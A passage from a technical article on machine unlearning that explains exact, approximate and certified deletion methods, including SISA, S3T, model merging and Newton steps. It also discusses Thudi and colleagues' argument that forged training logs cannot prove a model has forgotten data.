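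Alice may accept such risks when she asks for deletion, but Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned about the people whose data remains. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries (30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand), and the person who earns 70 thousand then withdraws. The company now publishes the lower of the two middle salaries among the remaining four, which is 40 thousand. This reveals the salary of someone who didn't ask for deletion, even though the company recomputed the median from the retain set, as exact unlearning requires.

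A median can be a real person's number even before any deletions, so publishing one is arguably careless anyway. Cohen and colleagues address this objection with a task that is safe as long as nobody deletes anything. They prove that a company can solve it once with differential privacy, but that if the company recomputes the answer after every deletion, an attacker who controls a small number of records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The number of records the attacker needs grows with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

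A simpler version shows how this works, though the attacker needs many more records. Each record is an item from a list. The company counts the copies of each item and publishes an estimate of how many of these counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has contributed 300 copies of every item. Other people's records are secret, and they contain some items once and the rest not at all.

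1. The attacker picks a group of items and deletes two copies of each.
2. A chosen item that is in the secret data now has 299 copies, which leaves a remainder of 2. A chosen item that isn't has 298, which leaves 1. All other items have 300 or 301 copies, which leave 0 or 1.
3. The company's new answer therefore tells the attacker roughly how many of the chosen items are in the secret data.
4. The attacker deletes a third copy of each chosen item, which makes the attacker's own copies multiples of 3 again, and picks another group.

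One answer reveals little, but enough of them together identify nearly all the secret records, unless the company makes its answers very inaccurate.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows that a proof of exact unlearning doesn't by itself protect the people whose data remains. They designed this task to be vulnerable, so the theorem doesn't show that deleting a photograph from an image classifier exposes everyone else in the training data. To protect the remaining people, they propose a separate requirement that someone who sees all the updated outputs should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what follows from the first output and the deleted records. A median fails this requirement, but a running total meets it because anyone who knows the first total and the deleted number can calculate the new one. That argument doesn't carry over to SISA, because retraining a shard uses the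 remaining records again.

### Exact deletion in language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set, such as example answers or a company's own documents. To pretrain with SISA on 20 shards, a developer would have to train 20 models, each on a twentieth of the text, and run all of them for every token of an answer. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same drawback of extra shards when adapting large models.

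A survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), calls SISA-style methods rarely practical for modern language models because they need specialized training pipelines and much more storage. Another, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that unlearning methods built into training mostly cover the further training of an already pretrained model. As with transfer learning, these methods can't delete anything from the pretraining data. Some researchers have begun to isolate kinds of data in separate modules during pretraining, as in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), but they aim to control capabilities.

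Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues apply sharding to fine-tuning with a method called S3T. It uses LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to the model's layers. The matrices in the top layer learn from slice 1. The developer then freezes them and trains those in the next layer down on slices 1 and 2, and so on. To delete a record from slice 3, the developer switches off the matrices that learned from that slice, and the model keeps running with the others. This requires no retraining and no separate checkpoint for each slice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, S3T handled 1,000 deletion requests 2.8 times as fast as SISA and 25 times as fast as full retraining after each request.

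They also used this slice-by-slice training on Llama language models of 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and report scores close to those from ordinary fine-tuning. On some of these tests, ordinary fine-tuning adds so little that matching it is easy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 50.5% before any fine-tuning, 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 51.6% after the slice-by-slice version. Results were mixed where fine-tuning helped more. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, ordinary fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 39.0% to 46.3%, while the slice-by-slice version raised it only to 43.0%. On a set of hard science questions, the slice-by-slice version scored a point higher than ordinary fine-tuning. The main tests of accuracy after deletions used image models, so they provide little evidence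 of how accurate a large language model would remain after hundreds of deletion requests.

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, avoid running many models at once by merging them into one. They fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each person's data, compute the change in each copy's weights, and add all the changes to the pretrained weights. To delete someone's data, the developer subtracts that person's change. Subtraction works here, unlike in an ordinary training run, because every copy starts from the same pretrained weights and is trained on only one person's data. The changes are terms in a sum, much as in Cao and Yang's method.

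To save storage, the developer doesn't keep the individual weight changes. It fine-tunes on the person's data again to find out what to subtract. This only works if the second run reproduces the first one's weights, which requires the same software and hardware. The developer also needs the data, so it can't use this method after erasing the record from storage.

Adding up many changes can ruin the model. When the researchers merged copies fine-tuned on 200 fictitious authors, the result was no better at questions about those authors than the pretrained model. To fix this, they choose a random direction, up or down, for each weight before training, and let fine-tuning move the weight only in that direction. They store a mask for each person that lists the weights that person's data moved, and apply only those changes when serving that person. Each mask depends only on one person's data and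 the random directions, so deleting one person leaves the other masks valid. With masks, the model gave the correct answers about the authors a probability above 90%.

Kuo and colleagues tested models of 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters and merged up to 2,500 copies. Initial training for 500 people took 10,000 steps, compared with at most 800 for a single model trained on everyone's data. Each deletion then takes 20 steps instead of up to 800. If every step takes the same amount of compute, the method uses less compute overall after about 12 deletions handled one at a time. The masks for 500 people take up as much storage as about 16 copies of the model, and they are useful only if the service can identify whose request it is answering.

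A developer can also leave the weights alone and put the examples in the prompt. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) chooses these examples by clustering the available ones. To delete an example, the developer updates the clusters, and the work doesn't grow with the size of the model or the dataset. The method can only delete data that the model receives through the prompt.

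*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) achieves exact deletion without shards by replaying training. The developer saves checkpoints and keeps a detailed record of the training run. To delete data, the developer returns to a checkpoint from before the data were first used and repeats the later steps without them. The method worked for language models with over a billion parameters, on a single GPU set up to give identical results each time. The tests did not include a series of deletions or the pretraining of a frontier model, which runs on many machines at once. A developer who didn't keep the necessary records during training can't use the method.

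## Approximate unlearning and what it promises

A developer who trained a single model without shards can still edit its weights to approximate the result of retraining. This takes less computation than retraining because the developer starts from the trained weights and changes them in a single step or over a few epochs.

### Four ways to edit the weights

The simplest edit is to subtract recorded updates. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020), the developer records which examples each minibatch contained and how much that minibatch changed every weight. To delete an example, the developer subtracts the changes from all the minibatches that contained it, which requires no new gradients. The same subtraction gave the wrong answer in the one-weight example. Graves and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that the error is small when the deletion affects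 few minibatches. In their tests, accuracy stayed close to the original when they removed 1% of the minibatches or fewer. Beyond that it fell quickly, though a little further training restored it.

A 1% limit on affected minibatches doesn't cover many people. With 50,000 examples in minibatches of 50, each epoch has 1,000 minibatches, so ten scattered records affect about 1% of them. Subtracting a minibatch's update also undoes what the model learned from the other 49 examples in it. For a model with 10 million four-byte weights, storing one update takes 40 megabytes, and storing the updates from 10,000 training steps takes 400 gigabytes.

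Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, instead calculate where retraining would end up. Once training has brought the loss to its minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Without the deleted example they no longer balance, and the remaining examples pull the weights toward a new minimum. A Newton step estimates how far away that minimum is by dividing the pull by the curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Leaving out a term that penalizes large weights, the update is

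new w = w + H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the deleted example, and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss on the retain set. Multiplying by the inverse of H is the many-weight version of dividing by the curvature. If the one-weight model trains to the minimum on 4 and 2, it ends at w = 3. The gradient for the 4 is then 3 − 4 = −1 and the curvature of the remaining loss is 1, so the step gives w = 2, exactly where training on the 2 alone would end.

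The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, a standard method for linear classification, the curvature varies and a small error remains. The direction of that error could reveal the deleted example, so Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding a random term to the loss before training. Each deletion adds to a running bound on the error, and the developer retrains when the bound exceeds what the random term can hide. For a classifier of a million photographs of scenes, accepting a fall in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed over 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes to train the classifier.

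That classifier was only a linear layer on top of a network pretrained on other data, and the deletions did not change the network. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a network with 10 million weights it would have 100 trillion entries. Developers of larger models have to approximate the Hessian.

Gradient ascent needs no Hessian. It moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, and it takes little compute because it processes only that set. It is hard to know when to stop. If the one-weight model starts at w = 3 and the developer applies ascent to the 4 with a learning rate of 1, the first step gives 2, the retrained value. The next steps give 0, −4 and −12, and the weight keeps growing in magnitude. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that ascent can also make weights and gradients grow without bound in neural networks that use cross-entropy,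 the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

Ascent has a further problem if the forget set resembles the retain set. A model retrained without certain photographs of cats would still recognize most of them, because it would have learned about cats from the others. Raising the loss on the deleted photographs above the retrained model's loss damages the model's recognition of cats in general. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reports this effect for randomly chosen forget sets, and shows that in logistic regression, combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can move the weights steadily away from those of the retrained model. However, *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step succeeds for linear models and small two-layer networks under certain assumptions.

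The last method is to fine-tune the model on the retain set only. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from data they no longer see. But the method does nothing to directly remove the forget set's influence. Suppose each record in a linear model affects one weight that no other record affects. Once the model fits all the records, fine-tuning on the retain set gives a gradient of zero for the deleted record's weight, so that weight does not change. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) proves a result of this kind, in which the fine-tuned model still fits the forget set perfectly. Graves and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of handwritten digits for ten epochs without any 3s, and could still reconstruct somewhat recognizable 3s from it.

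### What a cheap edit misses

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, worked out which part of a record's influence is easy to remove and which part isn't. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the minibatch training described at the start.) They rewrote the final weights in terms of the starting weights w(0). The second training step uses a gradient at w(1), which they approximated by the gradient at w(0) plus a correction, the curvature times the distance the weights had moved. Doing this for all t steps gives

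w(t) ≈ w(0) − η × [G(0) + G(1) + … + G(t−1)] + corrections

where G(i) is the average gradient of minibatch i at the starting weights. The order of the minibatches makes no difference to the sum in brackets, so a record's share of it is easy to find. After m epochs with b examples per minibatch, the developer can remove that share by adding

(η × m / b) × (gradient of the loss on the deleted record at w(0))

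to the final weights. This takes one gradient computation, and Thudi and colleagues call it single-gradient unlearning.

The corrections are much harder to undo, because each multiplies the curvature for one minibatch by the gradients of earlier ones. The deleted record therefore appears in terms throughout training. With one example per minibatch, computing just the largest of these terms would take at least as much work as retraining. With b examples per minibatch, it would take about 1/b of that work, which can still be a lot.

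The original one-weight example shows the gap. It starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and takes one step on the 4, then one on the 2. The gradients at the start are −4 and −2, so the sum in brackets moves w to 3, and a correction of −1 brings it to its final value of 2. Single-gradient unlearning of the 4 adds 0.5 × (−4) and gives w = 0. Retraining without the 4 gives w = 1. The two results differ by 1, the size of the correction that the method leaves out.

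Thudi and colleagues call the straight-line distance between the edited weights and the retrained weights the verification error. Measuring it requires the retrained model, and a developer who has that model doesn't need the edited one. They therefore derived a substitute, the unlearning error, that the developer can compute from the original training run:

e = η² × σ × ‖w(t) − w(0)‖ × (t − 1) / 2

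Here σ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, averaged over the training steps, and ‖w(t) − w(0)‖ is how far training moved the weights. Later unlearning is less accurate when training runs longer, the loss is more curved, or the weights move farther.

Across 160 training set-ups on two image datasets, the correlation between the unlearning error and the verification error was 0.90 on one and 0.88 on the other. The unlearning error is good for ranking set-ups, but it does not estimate the size of the verification error. For a text classifier trained in the ordinary way, for example, the unlearning error was 85.1 and the verification error was 4.35.

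Thudi and colleagues also used the formula to train models that are easier to edit, by adding a penalty on the spread of the model's outputs. The penalty keeps the weights closer to where they started. On the text classifier, this cut the verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at about 92%. Image models lost more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one network's unlearning error fell from 132 to 98 while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, and the strongest penalty reduced accuracy to 35%.

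These experiments tested a narrow kind of deletion. Both models in each comparison started from a checkpoint already trained on the same dataset, for 10 to 80 epochs in the 160 set-ups. The "retrained" model then skipped one minibatch during further training. The verification error therefore measures how well the method undoes one late use of examples that had already been used to train the checkpoint. Thudi and colleagues also say they have no scale for deciding how small the error needs to be.

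### What certified unlearning guarantees

Certified unlearning provides such a scale. Guo and colleagues define it with the same kind of inequality as in Gupta and colleagues' guarantee for SISA, with ε and δ in place of α and β. A method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set E of possible models,

Pr(unlearned model in E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model in E) + δ

and the same holds with the unlearned and retrained models swapped. A positive δ allows for rare exceptions, and researchers usually keep it very small, for example 1 in 100,000.

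Suppose an auditor's test for traces of the forget set wrongly flags 1% of retrained models. Let E be the set of models the test flags, and let δ be zero. The value of ε then limits how often the test can flag unlearned models. It also limits how often anyone can correctly guess whether a model is unlearned or retrained, if both are equally likely.

| ε | e^ε | Unlearned models flagged, at most | Correct guesses, at most |
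|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

With ε = 0.1, no test does much better than chance. With ε = 5, the first inequality is useless, since 148 times 1% is more than 100%. Because 99% of retrained models pass the test, the swapped inequality ensures only that at least 99%/148, or 0.67%, of unlearned models pass. The guarantee therefore allows a nearly perfect test for the forgotten data. These are upper limits on leakage, and a method may leak less.

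*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that unlearning produce a distribution similar to that of some reference procedure that never uses the forget set. Its reference is a model that trains on the retain set and then goes through the same noisy unlearning steps, rather than a model that is only retrained. A procedure that ignored all data and returned random weights would satisfy this definition with ε = 0. The certificate covers what the model reveals about the forget set, so a developer has to report accuracy separately.

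The inequality comes from differential privacy, but differentially private training gives a stronger guarantee because it limits every record's influence before anyone knows which records people will want deleted. A private model therefore already meets the standard for deleting any one record, without modification. For k records, the guarantee weakens to kε, so training with ε = 0.1 gives only ε = 5 for a forget set of 50, and δ grows by a factor of about 7,400.

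Certified unlearning can use less noise than differential privacy because it has to hide only the removed data. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) illustrates this with medians. Suppose salaries can range from 0 to 1,000,000, and the retain set is 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000. One extra salary could have shifted this median by at most 5,000, if the median of an even number of salaries is the average of the middle two. Noise on that scale hides whether the salary was there. Differential privacy has to allow for every possible dataset, including one with salaries only at the extremes, where one person can shift the median by 500,000, so it needs 100 times as much noise.

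### Which proofs cover neural networks

The first certificates covered only convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl. If the bowl has a single lowest point, retraining has a definite endpoint, and a proof can bound how far the edited weights are from it. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, so retraining without the deleted record may end in a different one, and the curvature around the old weights gives little information about that valley.

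*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the Newton step to nonconvex losses by capping the size of the weights, which limits the distance between the old and new minima. The error bound is looser than for convex losses. Where the loss curves downward, an ordinary Newton step can move in the wrong direction. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to make the curvature positive by adding a constant to it in every direction.

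*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) also doesn't require a convex loss. The developer returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains it on the retain set and adds noise at the end. The proof does assume a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes no faster than some fixed rate. Koloskova and colleagues object that this rate is hard to calculate for modern networks, and that the noise the method needs grows exponentially with it.

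Their own method makes no assumption about the loss. The developer first shrinks the weights if their overall length exceeds a limit C₀. Now compare a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a model trained on the retain set alone. After shrinking, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Each later step uses only the retain set, caps the length of the gradient at C₁ and adds random noise. The cap limits how much a step can drive the two runs apart, whatever the shape of the loss, while the noise builds up until it hides the gap. In the simplest version, T steps require noise with variance

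9 × log(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T)

per step. Lowering ε from 5 to 0.1 multiplies this by 2,500. More steps allow less noise per step, up to T = C₀/(ηC₁), after which the requirement rises again.

| Method | What its proof assumes about the loss |
|---|---|
| Newton step of Guo and colleagues | Convex, with curvature that changes gradually |
| Newton step in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* | Smooth, with known limits on its curvature |
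| *Rewind-to-Delete* | Smooth |
| Noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues | Nothing |

Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a network of about 20,000 weights, with ε = 1. The noise added to the weights first cut accuracy to almost zero. The developer can then fine-tune without noise, since further training on the retain set can't weaken the guarantee. The model regained 40% accuracy after 10 epochs in total, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% after 23, compared with 30. The saving almost disappeared with a pretrained network on CIFAR-100, where they applied unlearning only to the last three layers. Reaching 60% took 32 epochs with unlearning and 34 with retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% on that task, even with ε = 50. Koloskova and colleagues expect very large models to be harder, because the method adds noise to every weight.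 The experiments show that certified unlearning is possible for neural networks, but not that it would save much work on a large language model.

A certificate does not hold if the model violates its assumptions. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) applied a Newton-type method, whose certificate assumes a convex loss, to a nonconvex image classifier. Their audit indicated that the true ε was above 142.

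### Three meanings of "close to retrained"

A claim of approximate unlearning may mean close weights, close distributions of models or similar behaviour, and a method can meet one of these standards but fail another.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which the weights are close but their distributions are not. In a linear model where each record has its own weight, the weight for record 7 stays at exactly zero if the record was never in the training data. Suppose an unlearning method shrinks that weight to 0.001. The edited and retrained weights are almost identical, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that record 7 was there. Retraining never produces that value, so no ε, however large, gives a guarantee with a small δ. If the developer adds noise much larger than 0.001 to both models, the trace becomes hard to detect, even though the distance between the models before the noise is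 the same. A small distance therefore protects the deleted record only if noise hides the remaining difference. In a later paper, Thudi and colleagues also object to judging unlearning by closeness of weights, because forging can make an unedited model pass as retrained.

Conversely, when a developer retrains from scratch twice, ε is zero but the weights usually differ, as with models A and C earlier.

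Two networks can behave identically even if their weights differ greatly. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves every output unchanged. Matching behaviour doesn't imply a close distribution of weights either. Suppose the later layers of a network ignore one neuron, and the weights leading into that neuron still encode a deleted record. No query to the model would reveal the record, but anyone who downloaded the weights could read it. Conversely, a model's outputs depend only on its weights, so a certificate for the weights also limits what any test of behaviour could detect.

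Researchers often summarize a model's behaviour with a single score, such as the confidence of a membership inference test. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi and colleagues applied the subtraction method of Graves and colleagues in 27 training set-ups and compared this score with the verification error. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, so a better score on the membership test did not mean the weights were closer to those of a retrained model.

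## The argument that weights cannot prove unlearning

Different minibatches can have the same effect on a model. In the one-weight example, a minibatch containing 1 and 3 pulls the weight toward 2, and so does one containing two 2s. Thudi and colleagues' 2021 paper, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, uses this fact to argue that neither a model's weights nor a complete training log can prove that the model has forgotten anything. They presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2022.

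Their argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier work counts a record as unlearned if training without the record could have produced the model's weights.
2. Training with the record and training without it can produce the same weights.
3. A company can therefore leave its model unchanged and satisfy the definition.

The same model would then be both unlearned and not unlearned, which they take as proof that no definition based on weights can work.

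They compare training to building a Lego castle from blocks lent by friends. One friend wants his block back. If another friend has lent an identical block that is still in the box, the builder could hand that one over and leave the castle standing, which may seem fair. But a builder who is good at painting could disguise the borrowed block as someone else's and claim never to have used it, which corresponds to forging a training log.

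### Proof of learning

Thudi and colleagues borrowed a method for settling ownership disputes to describe exactly how a model got its weights. If a thief copies a model and claims to have trained it, the weights alone don't show who is lying. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the real trainer keep a log as evidence that they did the work. A company that pays strangers to run part of its training could use the same kind of log to check that they did it. Three of that paper's authors, including Thudi, later worked on the critique of unlearning.

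The log contains a checkpoint every few steps, a list of the records in each minibatch, a digital fingerprint of those records, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. In a dispute, the verifier does the following:

1. Check the starting weights. They must look like random draws from the distribution the trainer names or, for a pretrained model, come with a log of their own.
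2. Find the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints in each epoch.
3. Repeat the training between those checkpoints on the listed records.
4. Accept the log if the recomputed weights are close enough to the logged ones.

The verifier can't demand a perfect match, because processors round numbers slightly differently and even an honestly recorded step gives a slightly different result when repeated. This difference is called the reproduction error. Jia and colleagues leave the tolerance to be set case by case. One rule of thumb they offer is the average size of a few training updates, which is generous because it allows an error as large as a whole update.

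They assume the thief has the final weights, the network's design and all the training data, but not the starting weights, the order of the minibatches or the other random choices made during training. According to their analysis, working backward from the final weights to a consistent log would then take at least as much computation as training. So a log that passes is good evidence that its owner did the training, but weaker evidence about which data the owner used.

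### What it means to forge a log

Thudi and colleagues call a log valid if every step in it can be reproduced within a tolerance ε:

distance between w(i+1) and update(w(i), x(i)) ≤ ε, for every step i

Here w(i) is a checkpoint, x(i) is the minibatch logged for it, and update(…) is the training rule. This ε is a distance between weights and is unrelated to the ε of certified unlearning.

Suppose the training data are the five numbers 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The one-weight model starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and trains on two numbers at a time, so each step moves the weight halfway to the minibatch's average. After two steps, the owner of the 3 asks for its deletion. The company changes nothing in the model and edits the log:

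| Step | Weight before | Minibatch in the true log | Minibatch in the forged log | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.25 |

A verifier who recomputes the forged log gets the right weight at every step, and the 3 appears nowhere in it.

A forging map is a rule that takes any log one dataset can produce, keeps all the checkpoints, and replaces the minibatches with ones from a second dataset so that the log stays valid within ε. If such a map exists, the second dataset "forges" the first. If maps exist in both directions, the two datasets are forgeable.

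A forging map is much harder to find than a single forged log. Another run on the five numbers might include a minibatch of 2 and 3, whose average is 2.5. Without the 3, no minibatch has an average above 2, so the best replacement misses the logged weight by 0.25. The retain set therefore forges the full dataset only if the verifier tolerates an error of at least 0.25. If the company has to delete one of the 2s instead, the remaining 1, 2, 2 and 3 can exactly reproduce every possible step on the full dataset, and vice versa, so the two datasets are forgeable with zero error. Thudi and colleagues prove that two datasets are forgeable with zero error exactly when they can produce the same sequences of weights.

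Thudi and colleagues also describe two conditions that make forging easy. The first is that the dataset contains near-duplicates of the records being replaced. If changing a record by some distance changes the update by at most L times that distance, any replacement within ε/L of the original will pass. The second is that the dataset is varied enough to contain, for every update the original data could produce, a minibatch with nearly the same effect. Such a dataset could be used to forge a whole class of datasets, though they expect this "universal" forger would be hard to build.

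### The theorem

Their main theorem needs neither condition. It relies on the fact that averages of many random examples are all close to each other.

From a fixed set of weights, a training step on one randomly drawn example leads to new weights that depend on the example. These new weights have mean μ and total variance σ², which is the sum of the variances of the individual weights. A minibatch step averages over b examples, so the weights it leads to have the same mean but 1/b of the variance. Their expected squared distance from μ is therefore σ²/b.

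Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability. If a quantity can't be negative and has an average of A, then it reaches c or more with a probability of at most A/c. (If the average household owns one car, at most a tenth of households can own ten or more.) Applied to the squared distance, with c = ε², this gives

probability that a minibatch's result is ε or more from μ ≤ σ²/(bε²)

Call the right-hand side q. The rest of the proof combines such probabilities:

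1. The minibatch that the company wants to replace is within ε of μ with a probability of at least 1 − q.
2. The other dataset offers n minibatches. The probability that all of them are too far away is at most qⁿ, so at least one is within ε of μ with a probability of at least 1 − qⁿ.
3. If both are within ε of μ, they are within 2ε of each other. The verifier therefore has to tolerate 2ε.
4. A log has up to m steps, and the original dataset can produce α different logs. A forging map must work for every step of every log.

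The probability that a forging map exists is therefore at least

[(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)]^(mα)

The final multiplication treats the training steps as independent, although they share the same data. This matters little when q is small, because adding up the chances of failure, which doesn't require independence, gives nearly the same number.

Suppose a company wants to forge a single log of 1,000 steps, with σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and plenty of candidate minibatches. Then α is 1, the term with qⁿ hardly matters, and the result depends on the size of the minibatches:

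| Examples per minibatch | q | Guaranteed probability of forging the log |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | above 1 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | practically zero (about 10⁻⁴⁶) |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |

For ordinary minibatches, the theorem guarantees nothing at this tolerance. This doesn't show that forging is hard, because Markov's inequality has to hold even for the worst possible spread of values. With 1,000 examples, a typical minibatch's result is about 0.03 from μ, well within the 0.1 allowed. If the results are spread roughly in a bell curve over many weights, almost all of them will be within that tolerance.

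The guarantee is much weaker for a full forging map, because α is enormous. If a dataset has only ten minibatches and any of them can come next at each of 1,000 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible logs. Guaranteeing a probability of 0.90 would then require minibatches of about 10¹⁰⁰⁶ examples. Thudi and colleagues therefore reason about the limit, where a company that can keep collecting data and make its minibatches as large as it likes can push the probability as close to 1 as it wants. They conclude that, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of some larger finite dataset that a completely separate dataset can forge.

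They conclude that unlearning with minibatch training is "not well-defined over the logs". A general definition has to work for all finite datasets, so a single kind of dataset where it fails refutes it. That is a fair way to refute a definition, but we can infer little from it about any particular company. The theorem guarantees a forgery for a larger dataset that contains the company's data and is processed in gigantic minibatches, and the company may never have trained on anything like it.

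The proof also requires the original minibatch to have an average effect. More candidates can't make up for an unusual original. With a million examples per minibatch, going from one candidate to an unlimited number raises the guarantee only from 0.82 to 0.90. The proof covers steps with unusual effects least well, and those steps may well contain the records that most need deleting.

### The experiment

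Thudi and colleagues tested forging on LeNet5, a small early image classifier, trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They picked training steps that had used a particular image and randomly searched the other images for a minibatch that would produce nearly the same weights. They measured the error as the straight-line distance between the weights the replacement produced and the logged weights.

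With 1,000 images per minibatch, the error was around 10⁻⁶ over 100 trials, each with a randomly chosen image and checkpoint. Larger minibatches reduced the error far more than a larger pool of images to choose from, as the theorem predicts. When the researchers chose from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

A small forging error can still be as large as the entire contribution of the image that the forger wants to hide. At the learning rate of 0.01 used by Thudi and colleagues, one image in a minibatch of 1,000 changes the weights by its gradient divided by 100,000. If that gradient has a length of 0.1, the change is 10⁻⁶, which a forging error of 10⁻⁶ would match. Thudi and colleagues call forging practical because its errors are several orders of magnitude below 1, but 1 is an arbitrary benchmark. A more relevant benchmark is the error in reproducing an honest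 step, and *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that forging errors are often several orders of magnitude larger than that.

The experiment also forged individual steps rather than whole logs. A company would have to forge every step that used the deleted record, usually at least one per epoch. The results come from one small network trained on one easy dataset, and Thudi and colleagues describe them as a starting point for further study.

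### Why a log does not prove retraining

So far the argument seems to undermine only approximate unlearning. A company that actually retrains from scratch, or uses SISA, can answer that the deleted record played no part in computing the new weights, even if other training histories could have produced the same weights.

Thudi and colleagues argue against an obvious way for the company to convince a verifier that it has unlearned a record, which they call proof of unlearning. After retraining, the company hands over a training log in which the deleted record never appears. The verifier recomputes some or all of the steps and, if they match, accepts that the company retrained without the record.

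This fails because the company can cheat much more easily than a model thief can. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent an entire log. The company already has a genuine log of the original training run, so it needs to change only the steps that used the deleted record and can leave every checkpoint as it was. Thudi and colleagues compare the log to a photo album of the castle under construction, in which the builder has to retouch only a few pictures while a thief would have to fake them all.

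With SISA, a company may need to replace very few minibatches to forge a training log. In the shopping example, each shard holds 12,500 records in five slices, and each stage runs for five epochs. With minibatches of 100 records, training model 7 takes 1,875 steps. A record in slice 4 is used only in the last two stages, once per epoch, so it appears in 10 of those steps. A company that doesn't want to retrain model 7 has to find substitutes for only those 10 minibatches. Full retraining has the same weakness, because a dishonest company can alter the original model's log and present it as the log of a new one.

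The safeguards in proof of learning don't fully prevent this. The fingerprints stop a trainer from inventing data to fit a log after publishing it, but a forger can use real records from the retain set, and their fingerprints in a new log would be genuine. Checking only the largest updates makes the problem worse, because forging leaves the checkpoints unchanged, so the company can work out in advance which parts of the log the verifier will recompute.

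An auditor who had kept the original log would have a strong clue, because the forged log contains the same checkpoints, whereas honest retraining on different data would almost certainly produce different ones. Forging is therefore safest for a company that never gave anyone a log before the deletion request. Thudi and colleagues consider forbidding changes to a log, but point out that the company can create a new log that forges the old one. Honest retraining also produces a new log, so an auditor can't object to a new log alone. A rule that a company may train only once might prevent this, but Thudi and colleagues think it would be difficult to enforce.

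### Reachable weights and distributions of weights

The argument's weakest premise is that a model counts as unlearned if training without the record could have produced its weights. The main formal definitions of exact and certified unlearning require more than this. Some researchers have nevertheless written as if the premise were the definition, and others judge their methods by how close the edited weights are to those of a retrained model.

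Bourtoule and colleagues write that the new model should be one that "could plausibly have been trained" without the user's data, and in the same passage they define plausibility by their requirement of identical distributions. The quoted phrase alone sounds like reachability. The certificate of Guo and colleagues also compares distributions, and they rejected closeness of weights as a standard two years before Thudi and colleagues did. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier work compares distributions, but they state their premise in terms of reachable weights.

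The five numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the company deletes one of the 2s and leaves the model alone. The remaining numbers can produce every weight that the original five could, so by the standard of reachability the company has unlearned the 2 whatever happened in training. The probabilities are different:

| Average of a random minibatch | Trained on 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | Retrained on 1, 2, 2, 3 |
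|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 40% | 33.3% |
| 2.5 | 30% | 33.3% |

Doing nothing is therefore not exact unlearning, even in a case where forging works perfectly. It fails much more clearly if the company has to delete the 3, because the original training produces an average of 2.5 in 30% of steps and retraining never does. Even for a model trained for one step, a certificate would need a δ of at least 0.3, far above the usual 1 in 100,000.

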